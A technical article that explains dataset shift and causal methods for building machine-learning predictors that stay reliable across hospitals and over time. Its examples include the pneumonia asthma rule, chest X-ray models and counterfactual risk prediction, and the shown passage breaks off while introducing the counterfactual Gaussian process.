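# Dataset Shift and Counterfactual Reasoning for Reliable Machine Learning

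## Why a model that tested well can fail after deployment

Dataset shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to train a predictive model and the data it receives after deployment. If a hospital buys a new scanner, starts to admit older patients or changes its rule for ordering a blood test, a model that fitted the old records well can begin to make mistakes, even though the model hasn't changed. One line of research on the problem draws on causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. It aims to identify, before a model is deployed, which patterns in the training data depend on local habits or equipment, and to build the model on the other patterns. Much of this work comes from medicine, where records reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' conditions.

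### The asthma rule

An often-cited case goes back to the mid-1990s. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, looked back at a project that had compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The purpose was triage: hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home. On one of the project's datasets neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.)

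A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Transparent ML*, a talk on the same case, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. Without intensive care, asthmatics run a much higher risk, so a triage tool that followed the rule would have sent home people who badly needed hospital treatment.

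The researchers did not use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew several ways to repair, but they worried about patterns they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but they could see the weight responsible and change it by hand. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected the same cause for both but had not confirmed it.

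Ordinary testing could not have exposed this problem, because the training and test data both came from the same hospitals' past practice. The newer model was trained on 9,847 patients, and its AUC on the other 4,352 was 0.857, the best of the five methods compared. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of asthmatics went to intensive care, and that 4% die with such care and 20% die without it. The recorded death rate among asthmatics is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. If 11% of the other patients died, asthmatics will appear to have about half the usual risk in both the training and test parts of any random split, however many patients are added. A model that left out asthma would score worse. The held-out score is a sound estimate of how well the model predicts deaths under the old admission policy, but the triage tool would have replaced that policy, and an asthmatic sent home would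 have a 20% risk of death in this example.

### Four kinds of shift

A model predicts Y from inputs X, and P(X,Y) is their joint distribution. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found the same idea under half a dozen names in the literature and proposed a single definition, that dataset shift occurs when P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_target(X,Y). An environment is a setting with its own P(X,Y), such as a hospital, a season or a group of users. The joint distribution can be factored as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), and the usual types of shift differ in which factor changes.

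- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A clinic begins to see older patients, but the risk at each age is the same as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Flu is more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same.
- Conditional shift: P(Y|X) changes. A new drug halves the death rate among patients with identical test results.
- Policy shift: people change how they choose an action given what they know. A hospital stops sending asthmatics straight to intensive care.

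Moreno-Torres and colleagues link covariate shift and label shift to the direction of causation. They call label shift "prior probability shift" and conditional shift "concept shift". Covariate shift occurs in problems where the inputs cause the target, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift occurs where the target causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. They set aside cases where both factors change at once because these are rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

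Policy shift differs from the other three in that it names a cause of the change, and the change can surface in any of the factors. In the asthma case it surfaces as a conditional shift. The model's inputs did not include intensive care, so its estimate for asthmatics averaged over whatever care they got:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) × P(care | asthma)

The sum runs over the kinds of care. Changing the second factor moves the left-hand side from 5.6% to 20%, even if the patients' lungs are no different. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) makes the same point about this case: if the data had included intensive care, a model of death given asthma and care would have stayed valid under any admission policy. This holds only if intensive care fully explains the asthmatics' advantage. If they also come in sooner, some of the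 advantage would remain after accounting for care, and it might not carry over to a new setting.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured how much an image model's performance drops when it moves between hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained a standard neural network for images on the NIH data, on the Mount Sinai data and on both together, then computed its AUC for pneumonia on images it had not seen.

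| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on data from one hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The score of the network trained on data from both fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The two single-hospital networks showed no significant loss in Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

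The 0.931 is odd because it is higher than what the same network achieved at either hospital alone. The reason is that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of which showed it, than in the NIH images, where the rate was 1.2%. At those rates, nearly three quarters of all pairs of one positive and one negative image in the pooled test set had a positive from Mount Sinai and a negative from NIH. Anyone who can tell the hospitals apart will rank such a pair correctly without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking the images using only each hospital's pneumonia rate, which scored 0.861.

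A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of a typical image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital. The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments turned out to use scanners from different makers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

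In their most informative experiment, the researchers deliberately varied the pneumonia rate at two large hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. They drew cohorts of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5% and changing only how the cases were divided between the two. With an even division, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. A stronger link between hospital and disease therefore raised the score a developer would see without improving the score at a new hospital.

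Part of the gap in this study may reflect what "pneumonia" meant in each dataset. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive, a looser standard than at the other two sites, and most of its images were portable scans of inpatients, whereas all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The network trained on both sources still had the highest Indiana score of the three, though the intervals overlap heavily. Pooling the natural data may therefore not have hurt the model, but it made the internal test score misleadingly high. The hospitals also differed in patient age, disease rate, equipment and labelling all at once, which suggests that the mixed shifts Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside may be common when a model is moved to a new hospital.

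### Losses within one institution

A model can fail without moving to a different hospital. Subbaswamy's *Proactively Addressing Failures to Engineer Reliable Machine Learning Systems* describes a model that used laboratory tests to predict an adverse event. Trained on data from 2011 to 2013, it did very well on data from 2014 but deteriorated dramatically on data from 2015. Subbaswamy attributes the decline to a change in how clinicians ordered tests. He gives no figures, so the case illustrates the mechanism more than the size of the loss. It also shows that testing on data from a later year, though harder than testing on a random split, catches only changes that have already happened.

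A more recent example is a model that classified COVID-19 on chest radiographs, studied by Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*. The model's AUC was 0.76 on its first dataset, 9,860 patients from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, which extended to January 2022. As one check, the team redrew the original training partition 200 times. This was sensible because a lucky split can also produce such a gap, so a drop between two datasets doesn't by itself prove shift. Because this was a research model, the results are only weak evidence of how fast products in clinical use decline.

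### Correcting for shift with target data

The traditional remedy is to reweight the training data until it resembles the target environment. Each training example with inputs x gets the importance weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_train(x)

Let L(x) be the model's average loss on people with inputs x. The loss in the target environment is Σ P_target(x) L(x), which equals Σ P_train(x) w(x) L(x), where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_train(x). The second sum is a weighted average over training data, so a developer can compute it without target labels. Minimising it during training also makes the model fit the target population better.

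Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 patients, 800 of them under 65 and 200 older, then used in a clinic where 30% of patients are under 65 and 70% are older. Each group's weight is its share of the clinic's patients divided by its share of the training patients, which gives 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the younger group and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the older. If the model errs on 5% of younger and 20% of older patients, its error in the training population is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The error the clinic will see is the weighted one, 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%. The weighted estimate is less precise because so much of the weight falls on 200 people. The 1,000 records carry about as much information as 390 unweighted ones (by the usual formula, the squared sum of the weights over the sum of their squares).

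To reweight the training data, the developer needs inputs from the target environment, since P_target(x) is otherwise unknown. The training and target populations must also overlap. If the training data include no patients over 80 but the clinic has some, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing data.

Reweighting's assumption that only P(X) changes is the one most likely to fail. In the asthma case, if the share of asthmatics is the same before and after the change in admissions, every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the model unchanged. If the new setting has more asthmatics, reweighting puts more emphasis on the records that carry the misleading pattern.

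Unlabelled target data cannot reveal whether an assumption about the type of shift holds. Tasche (2023) describes estimating the target's class frequencies as an ill-posed problem in general, because many joint distributions of inputs and classes fit the observed inputs equally well. In an invented example, 20% of patients in the training data have flu, and fever occurs in 80% of those with flu and 10% of those without, so 24% of all patients have fever. At a new clinic, 45% have fever. Label shift assumes that the fever rates among people with and without flu stay the same, so the new flu rate q must satisfy 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45, which gives 50%. Covariate shift assumes that the flu rates among people with and without fever (about 67% and 5%) stay the same, which gives 33%. Both answers fit the unlabelled data, so choosing between them requires outside information. Tasche notes that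 a popular way to choose is to ask what causes what.

Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, call a method reactive if it uses data from the target environment to adjust the model. Often that data is not available in advance. A company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals cannot sample each one beforehand, and next year's data does not exist yet. Proactive methods do not need target data. Instead, the developer specifies which parts of the data-generating process may change and trains a model whose predictions do not depend on them. The developer must be right about what can change, and specifying this requires a language for describing causes.

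### A small causal vocabulary

A directed graph represents the causal process that generated a dataset. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The mechanism that generates a variable V from its direct causes, or "parents", is written P(V | parents of V). Selection diagrams add nodes to this graph to mark which mechanisms may differ between environments.

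Subbaswamy and Saria use a screening example with four variables. A hospital wants to detect meningitis, which can make blood pressure drop dangerously. Beta blockers, a heart medicine, also lower blood pressure. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis, and because it causes heart disease it also makes a prescription for beta blockers more likely. The arrows are:

smoking → meningitis, smoking → beta blockers, meningitis → blood pressure, beta blockers → blood pressure

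Smoking is a confounder of beta blockers and meningitis, a common cause that makes them occur together although neither affects the other. Blood pressure is a collider on the path between them, a node where two arrows meet. Unlike a confounder, a collider creates an association between its causes only when we look just at patients with a given value of it. Among people with low blood pressure, meningitis is less likely in those who take beta blockers, because the drug can already account for their low blood pressure.

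The rules of d-separation generalise this. A path between two variables, which may follow arrows in either direction, is active if it can carry statistical dependence. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed or giving it to a model as an input. A path is active when we condition on every collider along it (or on something the collider causes) and on none of the other variables between its ends. If no path is active, the two variables are independent given the variables we condition on.

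Now suppose the hospital has no record of smoking, and its model uses blood pressure and beta blockers as inputs. Two paths from beta blockers to meningitis are active. The path through blood pressure reflects physiology and should be the same anywhere. The path through smoking depends on how readily doctors prescribe beta blockers to smokers, which varies between doctors and hospitals. Ordinary training combines the two, and data from one hospital is not enough to separate them.

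How people enter a dataset can add another such path. If a local clinic treats heart patients, those who take beta blockers and do not have meningitis will rarely go to the hospital. Beta blockers and meningitis then both affect whether a person appears in the hospital's data, so presence in the data is a collider, and every analysis of those data conditions on it.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

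The notation do(A = a) is an intervention that sets A to the value a. In the graph, it deletes every arrow into A and leaves the rest unchanged. The potential outcome Y(a) is the value Y would take for a given person if A were set to a. The distribution of Y(a) can differ from the distribution of Y among people who happened to have A = a, because those people may differ from everyone else.

Subbaswamy and Saria follow a hierarchy from the causal literature that separates questions into three layers. The pneumonia example shows why these layers need different evidence. "What share of the asthmatics in our records died?" is a question about association, and the answer can be calculated directly from the data (5.6% in the invented figures). "What share of asthmatics would die if we gave none of them intensive care?" is a question about an intervention. The answer is 20% only if the few who missed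 intensive care resembled those who received it. If doctors had withheld intensive care only from the mildest cases, the true figure would be higher. The triage tool was trained on data that answered the first question, although triage depends on the answer to the second.

A counterfactual question concerns an individual whose outcome we already know. For example, if a woman with asthma went to intensive care and survived, would she have died without it? Even a perfect randomised trial can't answer this. Suppose a trial shows that 4% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% die without it. Of every 100 asthmatics, 96 survive intensive care. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived without it, 16 of those 96 would have died without it. If all four who die in intensive care would have lived without it, the number is 20. The trial results are the same in both cases. To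 choose between them, one has to assume an equation that determines each patient's outcome from its causes and a term for everything particular to that patient. One then changes the care in the equation while keeping the personal term fixed.

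## Write down which parts of the data-generating process may change

The statement of what may change, on which a proactive method relies, takes the form of a causal graph with marks on some of its mechanisms. Drawing one up takes five steps:

1. List the variables that matter to the prediction, including those that nobody recorded.
2. Draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.
3. Mark unrecorded common causes. If two variables may share a cause that nobody can name, join them with a two-headed arrow.
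4. Mark every mechanism that may differ between environments.
5. Check whether the proposed predictor depends on a marked mechanism.

Variables that reflect what staff do are easy to overlook. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) cites a model that used one hospital's records to predict death within three years. For 68% of the laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. Order times depend on hospital policy and doctors' preferences, which vary.

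### The aspirin graph

The standard worked example comes from Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. A hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and from whether the patient takes aspirin (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) raises the risk of lung cancer and of heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. Nobody recorded smoking. The arrows are:

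K → T, K → A, T → C, A → C

This is the meningitis graph with aspirin in place of beta blockers. The fourth step is new. Lung cancer and aspirin should affect chest pain the same way at every hospital, but the prescribing policy P(A | K) depends on local practice. The modeller therefore adds a node S to represent whatever makes hospitals differ, and draws S → A.

A predictor is stable if its prediction of T does not depend on S. P(T | A, C) is not stable, because aspirin (A) is a collider on the path T ← K → A ← S, and conditioning on it opens the path. Using only chest pain (C) doesn't help, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin and conditioning on it opens the same path. It also opens a second path, T → C ← A ← S, so what a given level of pain implies about T depends on how many patients are taking aspirin for it.

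If doctors at one hospital give aspirin to nearly all smokers and to few other people, a prescription is good evidence of smoking and therefore of cancer risk. At another hospital, where doctors prescribe aspirin equally often to smokers and non-smokers, a prescription isn't evidence of either. A model trained on data from the first hospital will therefore overestimate the cancer risk of patients who take aspirin at the second.

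The algebra agrees. Multiplying the four mechanisms and summing over the unrecorded K gives

P(T | A, C) ∝ P(C | T, A) × Σ_K P(K) P(T | K) P(A | K)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities of T add up to 1". The policy P(A | K) sits inside the sum, where it decides how much weight smokers get relative to non-smokers, so a new policy gives a new answer. If the hospital had recorded smoking, there would be no sum:

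P(T | A, C, K) ∝ P(C | T, A) × P(T | K)

The policy drops out because, for a patient whose smoking status is known, it contributes the same factor whether or not the patient has cancer. If smoking status isn't recorded, the only stable choice of inputs is none, which gives every patient the same risk, P(T). Graph surgery, covered in a later section, recovers some of the lost information.

### Selection diagrams

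The aspirin graph with its S node is a selection diagram, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) introduced in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria call a variable mutable if a selection node points to it, and they let its mechanism differ in any way and by any amount.

Leaving out a selection node also means assuming that the mechanism is the same everywhere. The aspirin diagram has no S → T edge, which implies that smokers have the same risk of lung cancer at every hospital. It also has no S → K edge, which implies that every hospital sees the same share of smokers. This second assumption is doubtful for real hospitals. If it is false, the path S → K → T is active and even P(T) differs between hospitals.

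The data alone cannot determine where the marks go. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result is to be applied in New York. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treatment cures 60% of one group and 30% of another, and that the second group makes up half of Los Angeles but 70% of New York. If the groups are younger and older people, the cure rate in New York will be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%. Now suppose instead that the groups are people with weaker and stronger language skills, which are merely correlated with age, and that New Yorkers are no older but learn languages earlier. The cure rate in New York will then be the unadjusted Los Angeles rate of 45%. The observed numbers are the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing why the cities differ.

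Whether a marked change causes problems depends on the question. The change marked by S → A undermines the diagnosis of lung cancer, but it would not undermine a randomised trial of aspirin for chest pain, because the researchers randomly assign who takes aspirin.

A selection node can even represent an arrow that exists in only one of the two environments. The usual theory still makes strong assumptions. As *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out, it assumes that the environments share the same variables and graph, and that the modeller knows which mechanisms have shifted.

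### Three kinds of mechanism change

Some changes are milder than "anything may happen", and a modeller who knows this can keep more of the data's information. Suppose that a chest-pain score follows the equation

C = c + 4T − 2A + u

where T and A are 1 for patients with lung cancer and patients on aspirin, and 0 otherwise, and u covers everything particular to the patient.

- Arbitrary mechanism shift: P(C | T, A) may change in any way, including the form of the equation. A hospital replaces its pain questionnaire with a different one.
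- Mean shift: only the intercept c changes. One hospital's nurses record everyone's pain a point higher.
- Edge-strength shift: the effect of one cause changes and the others stay the same. A stronger tablet takes off three points instead of two, but lung cancer still adds four.

For an edge-strength shift in the arrow X → V, Subbaswamy and colleagues give a definition that also covers non-linear equations. Let W be the other direct causes of V. The shift is a change in the natural direct effect,

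E[V(x′, W(x)) − V(x)]

which is the average change in V when X goes from x to x′ while the other causes keep the values they would have had under x.

All three kinds of shift can be represented with unstable edges. For an arbitrary mechanism shift, the modeller marks every arrow into the variable as unstable. If the variable has no causes, the modeller adds a node for its mechanism and marks the arrow from that node. For a mean shift, the modeller marks an arrow from the environment to the variable. For an edge-strength shift, the modeller marks only one existing arrow. This is a stronger assumption than marking the whole mechanism, because it treats all the other arrows as stable, but it lets counterfactual methods keep using them.

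### The graphical test

An unstable path is a path with at least one unstable edge. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a predictor P(Y | Z), with target Y and inputs Z, is stable if no active unstable path connects Z to Y and the mechanism that generates Y is stable. In the aspirin graph, the unstable edge is K → A. When the inputs are A and C, the path A ← K → T is active and includes this edge, so the predictor violates the first condition. Adding smoking (K) as an input blocks the path, and the predictor then meets both conditions.

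The chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied illustrate the test. In the causal graph, the hospital department influences both the chance of pneumonia and the style of the image, such as its orientation and colouring. The arrow from department to style is unstable because equipment and protocols vary. A model that uses the image and its style but not the department has an active unstable path to pneumonia. Adding the department as an input closes the path.

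The second condition is harder to meet here. Pneumonia rates differed widely between the hospitals in that study. If patients in the same kind of department also have different risks at different hospitals, the target's own mechanism is unstable, and no choice of inputs gives a stable predictor. A developer who focuses on scanners and image styles could easily miss this.

### When the graph is unknown or disputed

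For most prediction problems, nobody has a finished graph. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that experts are more likely to argue over single arrows than to agree on a complete directed acyclic graph (DAG), which has arrows but no loops. The paper sorts the possible arrows into sure, forbidden and unknown, and computes the answer for every graph that fits. In its four-variable example, three arrows are sure and three are unknown. Two of the unknown arrows are opposite directions of the same link, which leaves six combinations. One of these contains a loop, so five graphs remain, and the smallest and largest of their answers are the bounds to report. The number of graphs grows very quickly with more unknown arrows, so the paper then uses a numerical search instead of listing every graph.

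Their bounds are for causal effects, and they assume that the data include every common cause, which rules out the aspirin problem. But the idea also applies to prediction. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest checking how a stable solution varies across all the graphs the data allow, and a cautious developer could keep only predictors that pass the test on every graph.

A guessed graph sometimes has testable consequences. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* predicts hourly bike rentals from the weather, using 17,379 records. In its guessed graph, the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind change with the season, and unrecorded factors tied to the time of year affect both weather and rentals. If the graph is right, no subset of the inputs is stable, and a method that searches for a stable subset should do badly in a season missing from its training data. Such a method did clearly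 worse than ordinary regression in three of eight tests, with a squared error of 42.2 against 20.8 in the worst case, and about equally well in the other five. The paper takes this as some support for its graph, but the support is weak because the method can fail for other reasons.

Causal discovery means trying to infer the arrows from data. One family of algorithms tests which variables are independent given which others and keeps the graphs that imply the same pattern. Usually several graphs do. For example, X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are independent given Y, and imply no other independence. Padh and colleagues add that the tests are unreliable when they involve many variables, that early mistakes compound, and that other families of algorithms depend on untestable assumptions or sensitive settings. They judge that practitioners do not commonly rely on causal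 discovery.

Subbaswamy and Saria's *I-SPEC* (2020) works with the whole class of graphs that causal discovery yields. It pools data from several environments and learns a partial ancestral graph, which summarizes all the graphs that fit the independences in the data, including graphs with unrecorded common causes. A circle marks any arrow end on which these graphs disagree. Because the search includes the environment as a variable, the summary also shows which mechanisms may have differed between the training environments. The developer chooses which of these shifts to guard against, and the algorithm looks for a predictor that is stable under them.

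When tested on predicting which patients would die, this method reportedly produced a model that was robust to shifts, even without a full graph drawn first. The result doesn't show whether a developer would have thought to declare the right shifts, and the algorithm can't detect that a mechanism might change if it was the same at all the training sites.

### Graphs from language models

Several groups now ask language models for the arrows in a causal graph. The models were trained on a lot of text about what causes what, and asking them takes little effort. Their accuracy is hard to judge because the standard test graphs are on the web and a model may have memorised them. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), researchers gave the model gpt-5-nano the names of well-known networks and asked it to list their arrows. Its list was almost perfect for Asia, a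 small textbook network about lung disease. It got only two arrows right for a network of 15 arrows and none for another, and it returned an empty list for Alarm. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a language model to draft a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, reports similar probes and found no evidence of memorised graphs.

The test graphs are also imperfect. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) covers six published graphs and acknowledges that an arrow it counts as a false positive may be defensible, because the reference graph reflects some expert's choice of detail. It also asks about one pair of variables at a time and does not prevent the answers from forming a loop. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) is more careful. It keeps only the arrows on which the model's answers agree, then weighs them against independence tests on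 the data and lets either source overrule the other. Treating a language model as one fallible expert among several seems right. But a graph like Asia does not mark what differs between hospitals, so a high score on it is no evidence about the fourth step, on which stability depends.

### Errors in the graph

The most dangerous mistake is to leave out a common cause. If the modeller forgets about smoking, the diagram becomes T → C ← A ← S. With A and C as inputs, aspirin blocks the only path from S to T, so P(T | A, C) passes the test even though it actually changes from hospital to hospital.

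Adding too much to the graph is safer than leaving something out. Extra arrows, two-headed arrows or selection nodes leave every active path active, so a predictor that passes on a graph with extra marks also passes on the true graph inside it. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) likewise shows that extra marks make a diagram conservative for transferring results between environments, and the guarantees still hold. A modeller who suspects a common cause should therefore draw the two-headed arrow. Reversing an arrow is not safe in the same way, because it omits the true arrow as well as adding a false one.

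Simulations support the asymmetry. *Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) tests a method that decides which causal effects in a linear model can be computed from the data. It introduces deliberate errors into the graphs and compares the method's verdicts with those from the correct graphs. When common causes were removed from the graphs, precision (the share of positive verdicts that were right) fell to about 96.5%, while the share of effects declared computable rose from 92.5% to 94.8%. Precision was at least 98.9% with wrong or missing arrows and about 98% with surplus common causes. These losses are small, but the simulated errors were random, and experts' errors probably aren't, because people in one field tend to overlook the same unrecorded cause.

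Adding arrows to a causal graph as a precaution can make the bounds on an effect too wide to guide a decision. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), the widest bounds on a causal effect were 0.01 and 0.41 under the correct graph. With one wrong extra arrow they were −0.23 and 0.59, and with two they were −0.35 and 0.67. The wider bounds still contain the correct ones, but a decision-maker can no longer tell whether the action helps or harms.

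Some errors in a causal graph matter much more than others. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated traffic in which deleting one arrow barely changed accuracy, and concludes that the damage depends on the graph, the question and the type of error. An incomplete graph can also be better than none. In *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026), a model with a damaged graph had a bias ratio of 0.517 on partly simulated health data, against 0.883 for the same type of model with no graph. Both studies measured how well a model answers causal questions, so they are only indirect evidence about the stability of a predictor.

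The test covers only the mechanisms marked as liable to change, so a predictor can pass it and still fail when an unmarked mechanism changes. For example, a predictor that is safe against new prescribing policies can fail if hospitals also differ in how they score chest pain. There are also some shifts that few people would think to mark. Subbaswamy and colleagues mention that Amazon's supply chain forecasting algorithms failed when demand for household supplies jumped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

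Comparing data from two environments can help to place the marks, but a wrong graph can make them wrong. Suppose that two hospitals record smoking and have the same prescribing policy, but the second has more smokers. It will also have more patients on aspirin. A modeller who left out K → A can explain the extra aspirin only by a change of policy, and so marks a mechanism that never changed. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) proves that the smallest set of changes that explains the data is at least as large as the true set when the graph is missing arrows, and at most as large when it has surplus arrows. Adding arrows to be safe and then using an algorithm to find the shortest list of changes can therefore miss a real change.

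A modeller can also mark too many variables. Pearl and Bareinboim note that selection nodes on all variables would prevent any conclusions from transferring, because the environments would have no mechanism in common. In the aspirin diagram, two more marks would have this effect. After the modeller marks chest pain, the symptom no longer helps with the diagnosis and only P(T) is left, and marking lung cancer removes P(T) as well.

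## Predict outcomes under a chosen action when past decisions shaped the data

A modeller should nearly always mark the choice of treatment as liable to change, because many risk models are built to change it. Doctors use such a model to decide whom to treat, but it was trained on records of what happened under their earlier decisions.

### What an ordinary risk model estimates

Let A be the treatment a patient receives, with A = 1 for a drug and A = 0 for no drug. A model that predicts Y from X without regard to treatment averages over the treatments people received, as the pneumonia model did for asthmatics:

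P(Y | X) = Σ_a P(Y | A = a, X) × P(A = a | X)

The first factor describes how the illness progresses under each treatment, and the second describes the treatment policy. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) treats the asthma rule as an instance of this general problem. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient can safely go without the drug needs P(Y(0) | X), where Y(a) is again the potential outcome under action a (written Y[a] in the paper).

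The two quantities can differ greatly. In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and the drug halves the risk of death.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Mild, drug | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Severe, drug | 400 | 80 | 20% |

An ordinary model with severity as its only input predicts a risk of 120/500 = 24% for severe cases, but their risk without the drug is 40%.

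Adding the drug as an input does not solve the problem if severity is missing. The death rate is then 17% with the drug (85 of 500) and 16% without it (80 of 500), so a drug that halves everyone's risk appears slightly harmful. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same reversal in PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built on the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes, the model gives a risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. This is probably because the model leaves out earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk.

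Some developers instead train only on untreated patients, or only on treated ones. This has the same weakness, because untreated patients are not a representative sample of those whose treatment is still undecided. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

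Ignoring treatment is also risky. British general practitioners use QRISK3, which predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk, when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years, so a person may have a low predicted risk because similar people went on to take statins.

### From recorded outcomes to potential outcomes

Two assumptions connect the records to P(Y(a) | X). The first is consistency: if a patient received action a, the recorded outcome Y is Y(a). It fails if "the drug" covers several doses with different effects, or if treating one patient changes another's outcome. The other assumption is no unmeasured confounding. It holds if, among patients with the same X, the action they received is independent of Y(a). The derivation then takes two steps:

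P(Y(a) | X) = P(Y(a) | A = a, X)  (no unmeasured confounding)

P(Y(a) | A = a, X) = P(Y | A = a, X)  (consistency)

The last expression contains only recorded quantities. Like reweighting, estimating it requires overlap, here between treatment groups: P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the population.

Adding variables to X does not always make the second assumption safer. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a model of COVID-19 deaths, fitted to records of more than 17 million UK adults, in which current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The inputs included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so the coefficient for smoking left out the harm smoking does through the lungs. Respiratory disease may also be a collider between smoking and some unrecorded genetic risk. Although the model's developers had warned against a causal reading, the result almost led France to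 exclude smokers from its shielding policy.

The finished model can use fewer inputs than the assumptions require. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, write X* for the inputs available when a doctor uses the model. They first estimate the outcome under action a from the full X, then average over whatever X* leaves out:

E[Y(a) | X*] = E[ E[Y | A = a, X] | X* ]

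If doctors using the model cannot enter severity, the correct untreated risk in the invented hospital is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, not the 16% recorded among untreated patients. The developer still needs severity in the training data to calculate this risk.

### The counterfactual Gaussian process

Hospital records are harder to handle than this table. Staff take measurements at irregular times and treat patients in response to the results, and the treatments then affect the next results. Schulam and Saria's counterfactual Gaussian process (CGP) predicts a patient's whole future course under a stated sequence of actions,

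P({Y_s(a) : s > t} | H_t)

where a is now a list of future treatments with their times, and H_t is the history of measurements and treatments up to time t. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Given a few points on a patient's curve, it provides a prediction and a margin of uncertainty at any other time.

Schulam and Saria describe the record as a marked point process, a random sequence of times with some information (the "mark") attached to each. The model of each entry has three parts, all of which depend on the history:

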